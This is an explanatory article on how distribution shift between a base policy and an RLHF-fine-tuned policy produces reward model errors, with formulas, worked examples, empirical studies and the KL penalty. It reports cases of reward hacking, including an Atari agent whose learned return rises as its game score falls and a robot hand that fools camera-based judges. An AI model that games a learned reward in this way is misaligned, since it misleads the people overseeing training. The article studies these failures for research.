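# Distribution shift from the base policy to the fine-tuned policy as a source of reward model error

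## How a policy is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. People compare examples of the system's output, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it can score any output. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time.

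In the last step, the reward model replaces human judgement and scores outputs that nobody has compared. Training has also changed the policy that produces those outputs. This is a case of distribution shift, in which a model is trained on examples from one statistical distribution and then used on examples from another.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, and a trajectory is everything the policy does in one episode. When a language model answers a prompt, the model is the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the whole response is the trajectory. Two models that assign different probabilities to the same response are different policies, even if one is a lightly retrained copy of the other.

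### From demonstrations to a fine-tuned policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to turn GPT-3, which continues text, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate contractors' demonstrations of the desired behaviour on about 13,000 prompts. The model produced by this step is usually the base policy, written $\pi_0$, from which reinforcement learning later starts.

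The next step is to collect comparisons. In the standard version, described by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base policy generates two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank several responses at once, over about 33,000 prompts. People are asked for comparisons because they are bad at giving scores directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found the same with text.

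To turn choices into scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

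A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores $\hat r$ that make the recorded choices probable. Developers commonly start from a copy of the supervised model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss

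$$L(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l))\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the person preferred, $y_l$ the one that the person rejected, and the average runs over the comparisons in the dataset. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred response one point ahead. That comparison then contributes 0.31 to the average. If the reward model puts it one point behind, the contribution is 1.31, and at three points behind it is 3.05, so confident mistakes on recorded pairs are expensive. If three people in four prefer $a$ to $b$, the loss on that pair is smallest when $\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \log 3$, or about 1.1. Pairs that nobody compared contribute nothing at all.

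The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores, and researchers set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted the scores so that the base policy's samples averaged zero; Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with human-written reference summaries. The choice is harmless for training, since adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt raises all policies' average scores equally. However, if one response scores 2 on its prompt and another scores 1 on a different prompt, the scores alone are not evidence that people would like the first response more.

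The last step is reinforcement learning, which produces the fine-tuned policy, $\pi$. The policy starts as a copy of $\pi_0$ and generates a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the whole response, and an algorithm, in most of this work proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted from the score a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from $\pi_0$. They fitted the reward model to about 65,000 comparisons and ran this loop for a million episodes, and nearly all of the million responses were scored only by the reward model.

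### Two distributions

Call the score behind the human judgements the true reward, $r^*$. It is an assumption as much as a quantity: the Bradley–Terry model posits that such a score exists, and nobody observes it. The reward error on a response is then

$$e(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - r^*(x, y)$$

The level of the scores is arbitrary, so only differences in $e$ between responses to the same prompt do harm. An error of +5 on every response changes nothing, but the same error on only one response makes that response look better than it is, and reinforcement learning will make it more common. The average learned reward over any policy's responses equals the average true reward plus the average error, so a developer who watches only the learned reward during training cannot tell which of the two is rising.

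The average error depends on which responses are included in the average. Fitting generally keeps the error small on the reward model's training distribution, which produced the compared responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score responses from the fine-tuned policy's distribution instead. In the simple pipeline, the two distributions are the same at the start, because all the compared responses came from $\pi_0$ and the policy is still a copy of $\pi_0$. Ackermann and colleagues point out that they typically match only for the first training step.

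In practice, the reward model's training data often mixes samples from older policies and other models with human writing. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised policies and some from policies that had already been through PPO. Stiennon and colleagues published a full breakdown of their data, which they gathered over the course of a project without a systematic plan for which policies to sample. The counts for their final reward models add up to 64,709 comparisons. Only 1,051 of these, under 2%, pair two ordinary samples from the final 1.3-billion-parameter base policy. In 44% of the comparisons, one side is a human-written summary. The final 6.7-billion-parameter base policy appears in 650 comparisons, about 1%, and is never compared with itself.

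A policy can stay close to the base policy and still produce outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues wanted their KL penalty to prevent this, as one of its two purposes. But the penalty measures distance from $\pi_0$, so it serves that purpose only to the extent that the training data resembles what $\pi_0$ produces. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, this assumes that summaries from smaller supervised models and from people are similar enough to those from $\pi_0$, which is plausible for short summaries of Reddit posts but less obviously so elsewhere.

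The mismatch can also help. Stiennon and colleagues' data includes 4,037 comparisons between pairs of samples from an earlier reinforcement-learned policy, which had a KL divergence of 19 nats from the 1.3-billion-parameter base (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Their final policy of that size was 18 nats from the base. People had therefore already compared responses from a policy about as far from $\pi_0$ as the final one, although two policies at the same distance from $\pi_0$ need not produce the same kind of text.

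### Label error and prompt shift

Reward error here means a gap between the learned reward and the score behind people's judgements. A separate problem arises when the judgements themselves don't match what people want. Ziegler and colleagues found this problem with summaries. Their policies, trained on 60,000 labels, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time on the Reddit posts and 84% on the news articles. The labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and they could quickly check that a sentence was accurate by checking whether it was copied.

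The reward model in that case captured the labelers' choices, but the choices themselves were flawed. Ziegler and colleagues were also collecting new labels throughout training, the most direct remedy for distribution shift, so stale data was not the cause. They suspected that collecting labels continuously had made the problem worse, because it made label quality harder to check. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case in which people used two-dimensional images to judge whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

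Simple disagreement between labelers is a less serious problem. On one set of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such disagreement because it predicts the probability that one response is preferred to another. Collecting more labels averages out this noise, but not a habit that all the labelers share.

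Prompts can shift as well as responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on prompts from customers and from their own labelers, but used only customer prompts for reinforcement learning, which is a small shift. Stiennon and colleagues tested a large one by applying reward models trained on Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% at which labelers agreed with each other. This suggests that reward models can tolerate such a shift, at least in summarisation. A KL penalty does not protect against this kind of shift, because it compares two policies' responses to the same prompt. A policy identical to $\pi_0$ has zero divergence even on prompts unlike any in the reward model's data.

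### Early history

Christiano and colleagues trained policies on simulated robots and Atari games, collecting labels throughout training. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, their choices updated the reward model, and the policy trained against the latest version. When the researchers used only labels gathered at the beginning, the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers attributed this to the changing distribution of situations that the policy reached. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to odd behaviour. Keeping the policy close to its starting point later became an option for language models that could already write, but it was not an option here because the policies started from random parameters.

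A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, named distributional shift as one of the main challenges for the approach. They thought it was more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still sound. They recommended feedback during training as a partial solution, and wrote that it was unclear what a principled one would be.

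Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with a KL penalty adapted from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They noted that a policy very different from the original model would expose the reward model to a large distributional shift. They also compared policies trained on labels collected throughout training with policies trained on labels collected only on the original model's outputs. Both did equally well on simple matters of style, such as making a story sound more cheerful. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained on continuing labels, by roughly two to one on Reddit posts.

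Continuous labelling was nevertheless hard to run, because a bug in any one part stopped everything and bad labels could reach the reward model before anyone caught the labeller responsible. Ziegler and colleagues proposed working in batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. In each round they collected comparisons, fitted a reward model, and trained a policy against it with the KL penalty, then sent samples from the new policy to labellers for the next round. The reward model stayed fixed during each round of reinforcement learning while the policy changed.

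## Why a reward model errs on responses its training data rarely contained

A reward model can give wrong scores to responses that were rare or absent in its training data because there were too few comparisons to determine those scores. The scores can also be wrong because no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true reward, so fitting common responses well makes it fit others badly. Optimisation then worsens these errors by favouring responses that the reward model overrates.

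These causes call for different remedies. More comparisons of the base policy's responses will eventually make up for a shortage of data, but they will not fix a reward model that cannot represent the true reward. Even with extra data or a larger reward model, optimisation will still favour responses that the reward model overrates, although both leave fewer such responses to find.

### An example with three responses

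Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Learned reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

A is an ordinary answer, and B is a better one that the base policy gives about a tenth of the time. The reward model scores both accurately. C is a bad answer, but the reward model gives it a high score because of some superficial quality.

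This reward model looks excellent on the base policy's responses. Its mean squared error is 0.001 × 4², or 0.016. The base policy's average learned reward is 0.102, and its average true reward is 0.098. If a developer samples pairs of responses to test the reward model, about one pair in 500 contains C. Among pairs with two different responses, the reward model scores the better one higher 98.9% of the time.

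A policy that always gives C has a learned reward of 3, the highest possible in this example, and a true reward of −1, the lowest possible. The reward model's mean squared error on that policy's responses is 16, a thousand times its error under the base policy. Even if a policy gives C only half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each, the reward model's accuracy on pairs of different responses from that policy is just 20%. The reward model's scores haven't changed, but the pairs it ranks incorrectly have become common.

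### Too few comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 20 comparisons of two responses whose true scores differ by one point are enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5. The true gap is one point both between A and B and between A and C. A and B appear together in 18% of the pairs sampled from the base policy, so reaching that precision for them takes a little over 110 sampled pairs. For A and C it takes about 11,000, because C is so rare that only 0.18% of sampled pairs contain both.

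With less data than that, a single label can decide C's score. In 500 sampled pairs, there is a 37% chance that C never appears. Its score then depends on the reward model's initial parameters and on whatever the model has learned from A and B. If C appears once, against A, the true scores imply a 27% chance that the labeller picks C. If the labeller does pick C, no finite score for C minimises the loss, because raising the score always lowers the loss on that pair. The score rises until training stops or a penalty on large scores holds it back, which can leave C, the worst response, with the highest score.

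A real reward model is a neural network that computes every score from the text using the same parameters, rather than storing a separate score for each response. Training on comparisons of common responses therefore also affects the scores of rare ones, which is why the model can score new text at all. But many networks can fit the same comparisons about equally well and still give different scores to text unlike the responses compared.

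*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this by comparing 25 reward models. The models were almost equally accurate on data resembling their training data, but diverged on other data. They disagreed most when they came from different pretraining runs. The paper then used individual reward models for fine-tuning and for best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Each resulting policy was closely tuned to the reward model used to produce it, and disagreement between the reward models tended to grow with further optimisation. The paper concluded that the human comparisons do not fully determine the reward on the shifted distribution.

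*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a similar test with ten reward models, all trained from the same two-billion-parameter language model on the same roughly 50,000 labelled pairs. The models gave different scores to identical responses. The differences were more than a harmless constant offset, and the researchers attributed them to limited data and randomness in training. Such disagreement is evidence that at least some of the models are wrong. Models with the same data and architecture can also make the same mistake, so agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right.

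### A reward model that cannot represent the true reward

Leike and colleagues pointed out that a reward model with enough capacity and unlimited data from the right distribution can learn the correct reward. In the extreme case, it could be a lookup table with an entry for every response. In the example, such a table would eventually contain the right score for C, even if every comparison came from the base policy.

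Now suppose that the reward model is much more limited, and its score is one feature of a response, such as how confident it sounds, multiplied by an adjustable weight $w$. The feature is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, so the scores are 0, $w$ and $3w$. No value of $w$ gives the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. With unlimited comparisons sampled from the base policy, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at $w \approx 0.89$. C then scores about 2.7, close to the 3 in the table. Almost all of the informative pairs consist of A and B, which fit best at $w = 1$, and the rare pairs containing C lower the weight only slightly. Collecting more pairs from the base policy would not correct the error, because this fit already assumes unlimited pairs.

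For the policy that gives C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, the best weight is about −0.44. C now scores −1.3, which is near its true reward, but B, the best response, scores −0.44, which is below A. No weight is correct for all three responses, so the best one depends on how often each response appears.

Ackermann and colleagues made this argument in general form. Write $L_\pi(\theta)$ for the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs sampled from a policy $\pi$, and let

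$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta L_{\pi_0}(\theta), \qquad \theta_\pi = \arg\min_\theta L_\pi(\theta)$$

As developers collect more comparisons from the base policy, the fitted reward model approaches the performance of $\theta_0$. But the best parameters for the current policy's responses are $\theta_\pi$. By the definition of a minimum,

$$L_\pi(\theta_0) \ge L_\pi(\theta_\pi)$$

The two sides are equal when $\pi = \pi_0$. Once the policy changes, the left side is generally larger, and more data from $\pi_0$ does not close the gap. The fitted reward model is an inconsistent estimate of $\theta_\pi$, meaning that it does not approach $\theta_\pi$ even as the data grows without limit. The algorithm computes policy updates from the reward model's scores, so the updates have the same problem. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons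 and unlimited training.

The argument assumes misspecification, meaning that no available parameters reproduce the human reward. If some parameters do reproduce it, they give the true reward gap for every pair of responses. The expected loss on each pair is lowest at the true gap, so these parameters minimise the loss however often each pair appears. If the base policy also gives some probability to every response the later policy can produce, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\pi$ yield the same scores, up to a constant for each prompt, and the inconsistency disappears.

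Language models meet the condition on probabilities, at least formally, because their output layer gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. The condition on data is unrealistic. If a response has a base probability of one in $10^{20}$, a dataset of the base policy's responses will almost certainly not contain it. Even a perfectly specified reward model could still be wrong about that response for lack of examples.

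The inequality also does not give the size of the gap, and it compares $\theta_0$ with the best available fit, which may itself be some way from the true reward. In the one-feature example, optimising against the scores fitted to the later policy leads to A, whose true reward of 0 is higher than C's but lower than B's. Ackermann and colleagues propose approximating $\theta_\pi$ by reweighting the old comparisons, but they do not claim that this guarantees the optimal policy.

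The researchers illustrated the argument with a toy task in which an action is a point on a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface over it. Their reward model was a network with a single hidden layer of four units, too small to follow all the bumps. They measured its accuracy as the share of pairs from the current policy that it ranked in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy was high at the start but fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose for a while before it declined. The demonstration is clean because they chose a network that could not fit the surface. For a large language model scoring text, it is much harder to tell whether an error comes from misspecification or from a shortage of data, because nobody has unlimited comparisons to rule out the shortage.

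### How optimisation selects errors

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses can be positive or negative. If the policy drifted at random, it would produce some responses that the reward model overrates and some that it underrates, and the errors would partly cancel. But reinforcement learning favours responses with a high learned reward. Because the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, training favours large positive errors as well as large true rewards.

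Suppose there are 1,000 rare responses, each with a true reward of 0 and an independent error in its learned reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random response has an expected error of 0. The response with the highest learned reward has an expected error of about 3.2, and all of its learned reward is error. A test on randomly chosen rare responses would therefore badly underestimate the error on the highest-scoring ones, which fine-tuning favors.

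Selecting the response with the highest learned reward can still improve true reward, even though the learned reward overstates the improvement. If the true rewards of those 1,000 responses vary as much as the errors do, and independently of them, the selected response's learned reward averages about 4.6, of which half is error and half is real improvement. The outcome is worse when the errors are more extreme than the differences in true reward, or when the overrated responses tend to be bad ones, like C.

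Negative errors have a different effect. If the reward model had scored C at −5 instead of 3, the error would still be 4 points in size, but reinforcement learning would only have made C rarer. When a negative error falls on a good response, the policy never learns to give it. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to be accurate on situations the agent has never visited, both to encourage good behaviour it has not tried and to discourage bad behaviour it has not tried.

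An early experiment on Atari games showed what optimisation can do to a fixed reward model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games using the method of Christiano and colleagues, with up to 6,800 labels spread over training. In most runs, a program supplied the labels, preferring clips according to the game's score. The agents learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, and they beat pure imitation in most of the games.

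The researchers then froze the trained reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In the plot that Leike and colleagues reproduced, the new agent's return according to the reward model keeps rising while its actual game score falls sharply. The reward model had learned from labels collected throughout an earlier agent's training, but the new agent reached different situations, and no further labels corrected the loopholes it found there.

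This was a severe test, since the new agent started from scratch and nothing kept it near behaviour that the labels covered. The result shows that optimisation can find such errors without anyone designing inputs to expose them, but not how much of the original error came from limited data and how much from the limits of the network. Leike and colleagues noted that an agent can only feed the reward model a particular input by bringing about the right observations in its environment. A language model is less constrained, because it writes the text that the reward model scores.

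### Accuracy on artificially shifted text

Researchers can measure how a reward model generalises by changing its input text directly, without running any reinforcement learning. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public reward model on the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They created a distribution shift by machine-translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The reward model's accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals and, averaged over the three languages, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both.

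Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the reward model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance on the translated responses. Translated prompts reduced its accuracy much less, which agrees with the small loss that Stiennon and colleagues saw when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. This is only limited reassurance for RLHF, because RLHF changes the responses rather than the prompts.

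LeVine and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model is right about 80% of the time when it predicts a preference with 80% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.5 percentage points on the original text. It rose to 20.0 points with translated responses and fell to 10.8 points with translated prompts alone.

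In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses at random. When they changed a moderate number of words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. When they changed many words, its confidence fell as well, and it became better calibrated than on the original text. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words. If fine-tuning has a similar effect, the reward model would be most overconfident on responses only moderately unlike its training data, which a policy is likely to reach first.

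Translation and random word changes are only loosely comparable to fine-tuning, however. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift, and when a response is heavily damaged, the original human preference may no longer apply. Translation may exaggerate the problem, because a fine-tuned policy usually keeps writing fluent text in the same language. But neither method selects responses for their high scores, so both leave out the effect of optimisation.

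A reward model's accuracy can also fall because the new examples are harder to judge. To separate this effect from that of the shift, Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, compared reward models trained on a different kind of text with ones trained on the target text. On Reddit questions and answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, reward models trained on the English originals averaged 62% accuracy, against 66% for those trained on the translations. On ordinary, untidy Reddit text, reward models trained on a formally rewritten version averaged 67%, against 73% for those trained on the untidy text. The shift therefore accounted for about 4 percentage points of error in the first case and 6 in the second, and much of the remaining error would have occurred without it.

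A change from short to long text reduced accuracy far more. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on short fragments of arguments and used them to score student essays. Their scores correlated at 0.52 with the actual grades, compared with 0.86 for reward models trained on essays. Grading an essay is also a different task from grading a fragment, so length alone may not account for the gap.

### Accuracy during and after fine-tuning

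A direct test is to sample pairs of responses from the policy at several checkpoints during training, collect new judgements of them, and measure the reward model's accuracy at each checkpoint. Because this requires new labels every time, researchers have often used measures that require less labeling.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the current policy and recorded the difference between the reward model's scores for the two. The variance of these differences shrank as reinforcement learning went on, which they took as a sign that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart. The shrinking variance is compatible with falling accuracy but doesn't establish it, because the responses themselves may have become more alike. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives B has no variance in its scores,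 and every one of those scores is correct.

Another approach is to check whether reward models that score well on a fixed benchmark also produce good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, scores on RewardBench, the first such benchmark, had come to correlate negatively with performance after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder benchmark and examined the mismatch more closely. On most of its questions, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO. In best-of-16 selection, each reward model selected the response it scored highest out of 16 from a supervised model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. In PPO, each one supplied the reward for fine-tuning the same supervised model, with a KL penalty. The table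 gives the results for 14 of the reward models, omitting three that scored poorly on the benchmark. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their numbers are comparable only within a column. Before PPO, the supervised model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Starting model of the reward model | Comparisons used to fit it | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
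| Tulu 3 8B (6 reward models) | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (3) | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B (2) | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (1) | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2) | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and were the best at choosing among the supervised model's own responses. But they gave the worst results when used for PPO, and one of them barely improved the policy. We would expect this if they ranked the base policy's responses well but became less reliable once PPO had changed the policy. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, so training for too long doesn't fully explain the poor results. The gap also remained with a weaker KL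 penalty.

The Llama-based reward model in the fourth row did worse in PPO than the six Tulu-based ones in the first, although all seven used the same collection of comparisons. The training data therefore cannot explain the gap. The starting model also matters, presumably because it affects how the reward model generalises beyond the comparisons. Even a modest difference between starting models was enough, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank text from their own starting model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. In the Skywork rows, reward models trained on comparisons with different prompts from those used in PPO also lost a few points, which suggests that a mismatch in prompts matters too.

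These results are indirect because Malik and colleagues measured the quality of the final policies, not the accuracy of the reward models on those policies' responses. Also, only three of the reward models came from Llama. A poor policy can have causes other than an inaccurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments on how far apart a reward model's scores are for the policy's own responses. According to Malik and colleagues' summary of the findings, this spread affects the outcome of RLHF alongside accuracy. A policy can improve slowly even when the reward model ranks every response correctly, if the scores are all nearly the same.

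Accuracy on relevant text seems to be more informative than accuracy on a general benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used a gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement, to measure how much each policy improved, and compared this with the accuracy of the reward model used to train it. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement. The errors were also not equally harmful. Responses with mediocre scores can slow optimisation, so an error that lowers such a score may help the policy move on to better responses.

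Recent studies of language models as judges report similar results. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained judges on responses from the policy itself (Qwen3-1.7B), a stronger model from the same family (Qwen3-8B), or a Llama 3 model. All the judges improved on validation data from their own source, but those trained on the other models' responses brought no improvement on downstream tasks. The researchers suggest that these judges may have generalised poorly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that the most accurate judge on a fixed test may not provide the best rewards during training.

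*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the most direct measurement among these recent experiments, and its result is reassuring. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on questions with an answer key, so they could check all 25,600 responses in each run without asking anyone for labels. Their judge had been calibrated on other responses, but it stayed calibrated on the policy's responses as the policy changed. The average gap between the judge's confidence and the policy's accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. If the policy had been learning to exploit overrated answers, the reward should have risen relative to the accuracy.

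A reward model can therefore remain reliable while the policy changes, at least over 100 steps and on questions with a definite answer. Human preferences about summaries or advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so a growing gap between learned and true reward is harder to notice.

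## How the KL penalty keeps the policy near the base policy

One precaution against reward errors on unfamiliar responses is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from $\pi_0$. For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

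The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, a change to the policy that adds one nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the learned reward by more than half a point.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to limit the distribution shift and to keep the policy's responses varied. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only style.

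### The optimal policy

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the learned reward in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

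Now substitute this into the objective. The $\pi_0$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative for every other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

For any two responses, the formula implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

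If the base policy gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, however high the response's learned reward. Language models give every response some probability, so in practice the penalty's effect depends on how much extra reward makes up for a low base probability. An extra $\beta \log 10$ of learned reward, or about $2.3\beta$, makes up for a base probability ten times lower. A response with a base probability of one in $10^{20}$ needs about $46\beta$ more reward to be as likely under the optimal policy as a response that the base policy almost always gives. That is 46 points at $\beta = 1$ but only 2.3 points at $\beta = 0.05$.

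Only the ratio $\hat r / \beta$ appears in the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Values of $\beta$ from different projects are therefore hard to compare unless the projects scale their rewards the same way. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, scaled their reward model's scores to have a variance of 1 on the base policy's samples.

The table gives the optimal policy for the three-response example at several values of $\beta$. The first row is the base policy, which the optimal policy approaches as $\beta$ grows without limit. The last row is the limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.

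| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.108 | 0.857 | 5.68 | 2.68 | −0.75 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.91 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

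At $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the good response B more than twice as often as before and C remains rare, as developers want. C starts out 900 times rarer than A, and its three-point lead in learned reward multiplies its probability relative to A by only 20. That multiplier rises to about 400 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.3$, which far exceeds 900. C becomes the most common response once $\beta$ falls below about 0.43.

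A small $\beta$ can do harm by amplifying the reward model's errors. A reward error of $e$ multiplies a response's relative probability by $\exp(e/\beta)$, on top of the effect of its true reward. For C, which has an error of 4, this factor is 55 at $\beta = 1$ and over 600,000 at $\beta = 0.3$. If the reward model scored C correctly at −1, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.3$ would give B about 76% of the time and have a true reward of 0.76, far higher than any in the table. The best $\beta$ therefore depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which nobody has measured.

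In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the formula as a Bayesian update, which combines a prior distribution with evidence to give a posterior. The base policy is the prior, $\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Maximising $J$ is then a standard way of approximating that posterior. On this view the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward model, because without it the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses and loses the variety of the base policy.

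Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can fail either by defining the wrong posterior or by approximating the right one badly. An inaccurate reward model causes the first kind of failure, and better optimisation then only brings the policy closer to the wrong target. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view is of little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM* that trained policies can miss the optimum $\pi^*$ because models have finite capacity and optimisation is imperfect. This matters in practice, where the KL penalty can act much like stopping training early.

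### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. RLHF uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$, usually called the reverse KL, which averages over the fine-tuned policy's responses. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, averages over the base policy's responses. The reverse KL is large when the fine-tuned policy often gives responses that were rare under the base policy. The forward KL is large when the fine-tuned policy has stopped giving responses that used to be common.

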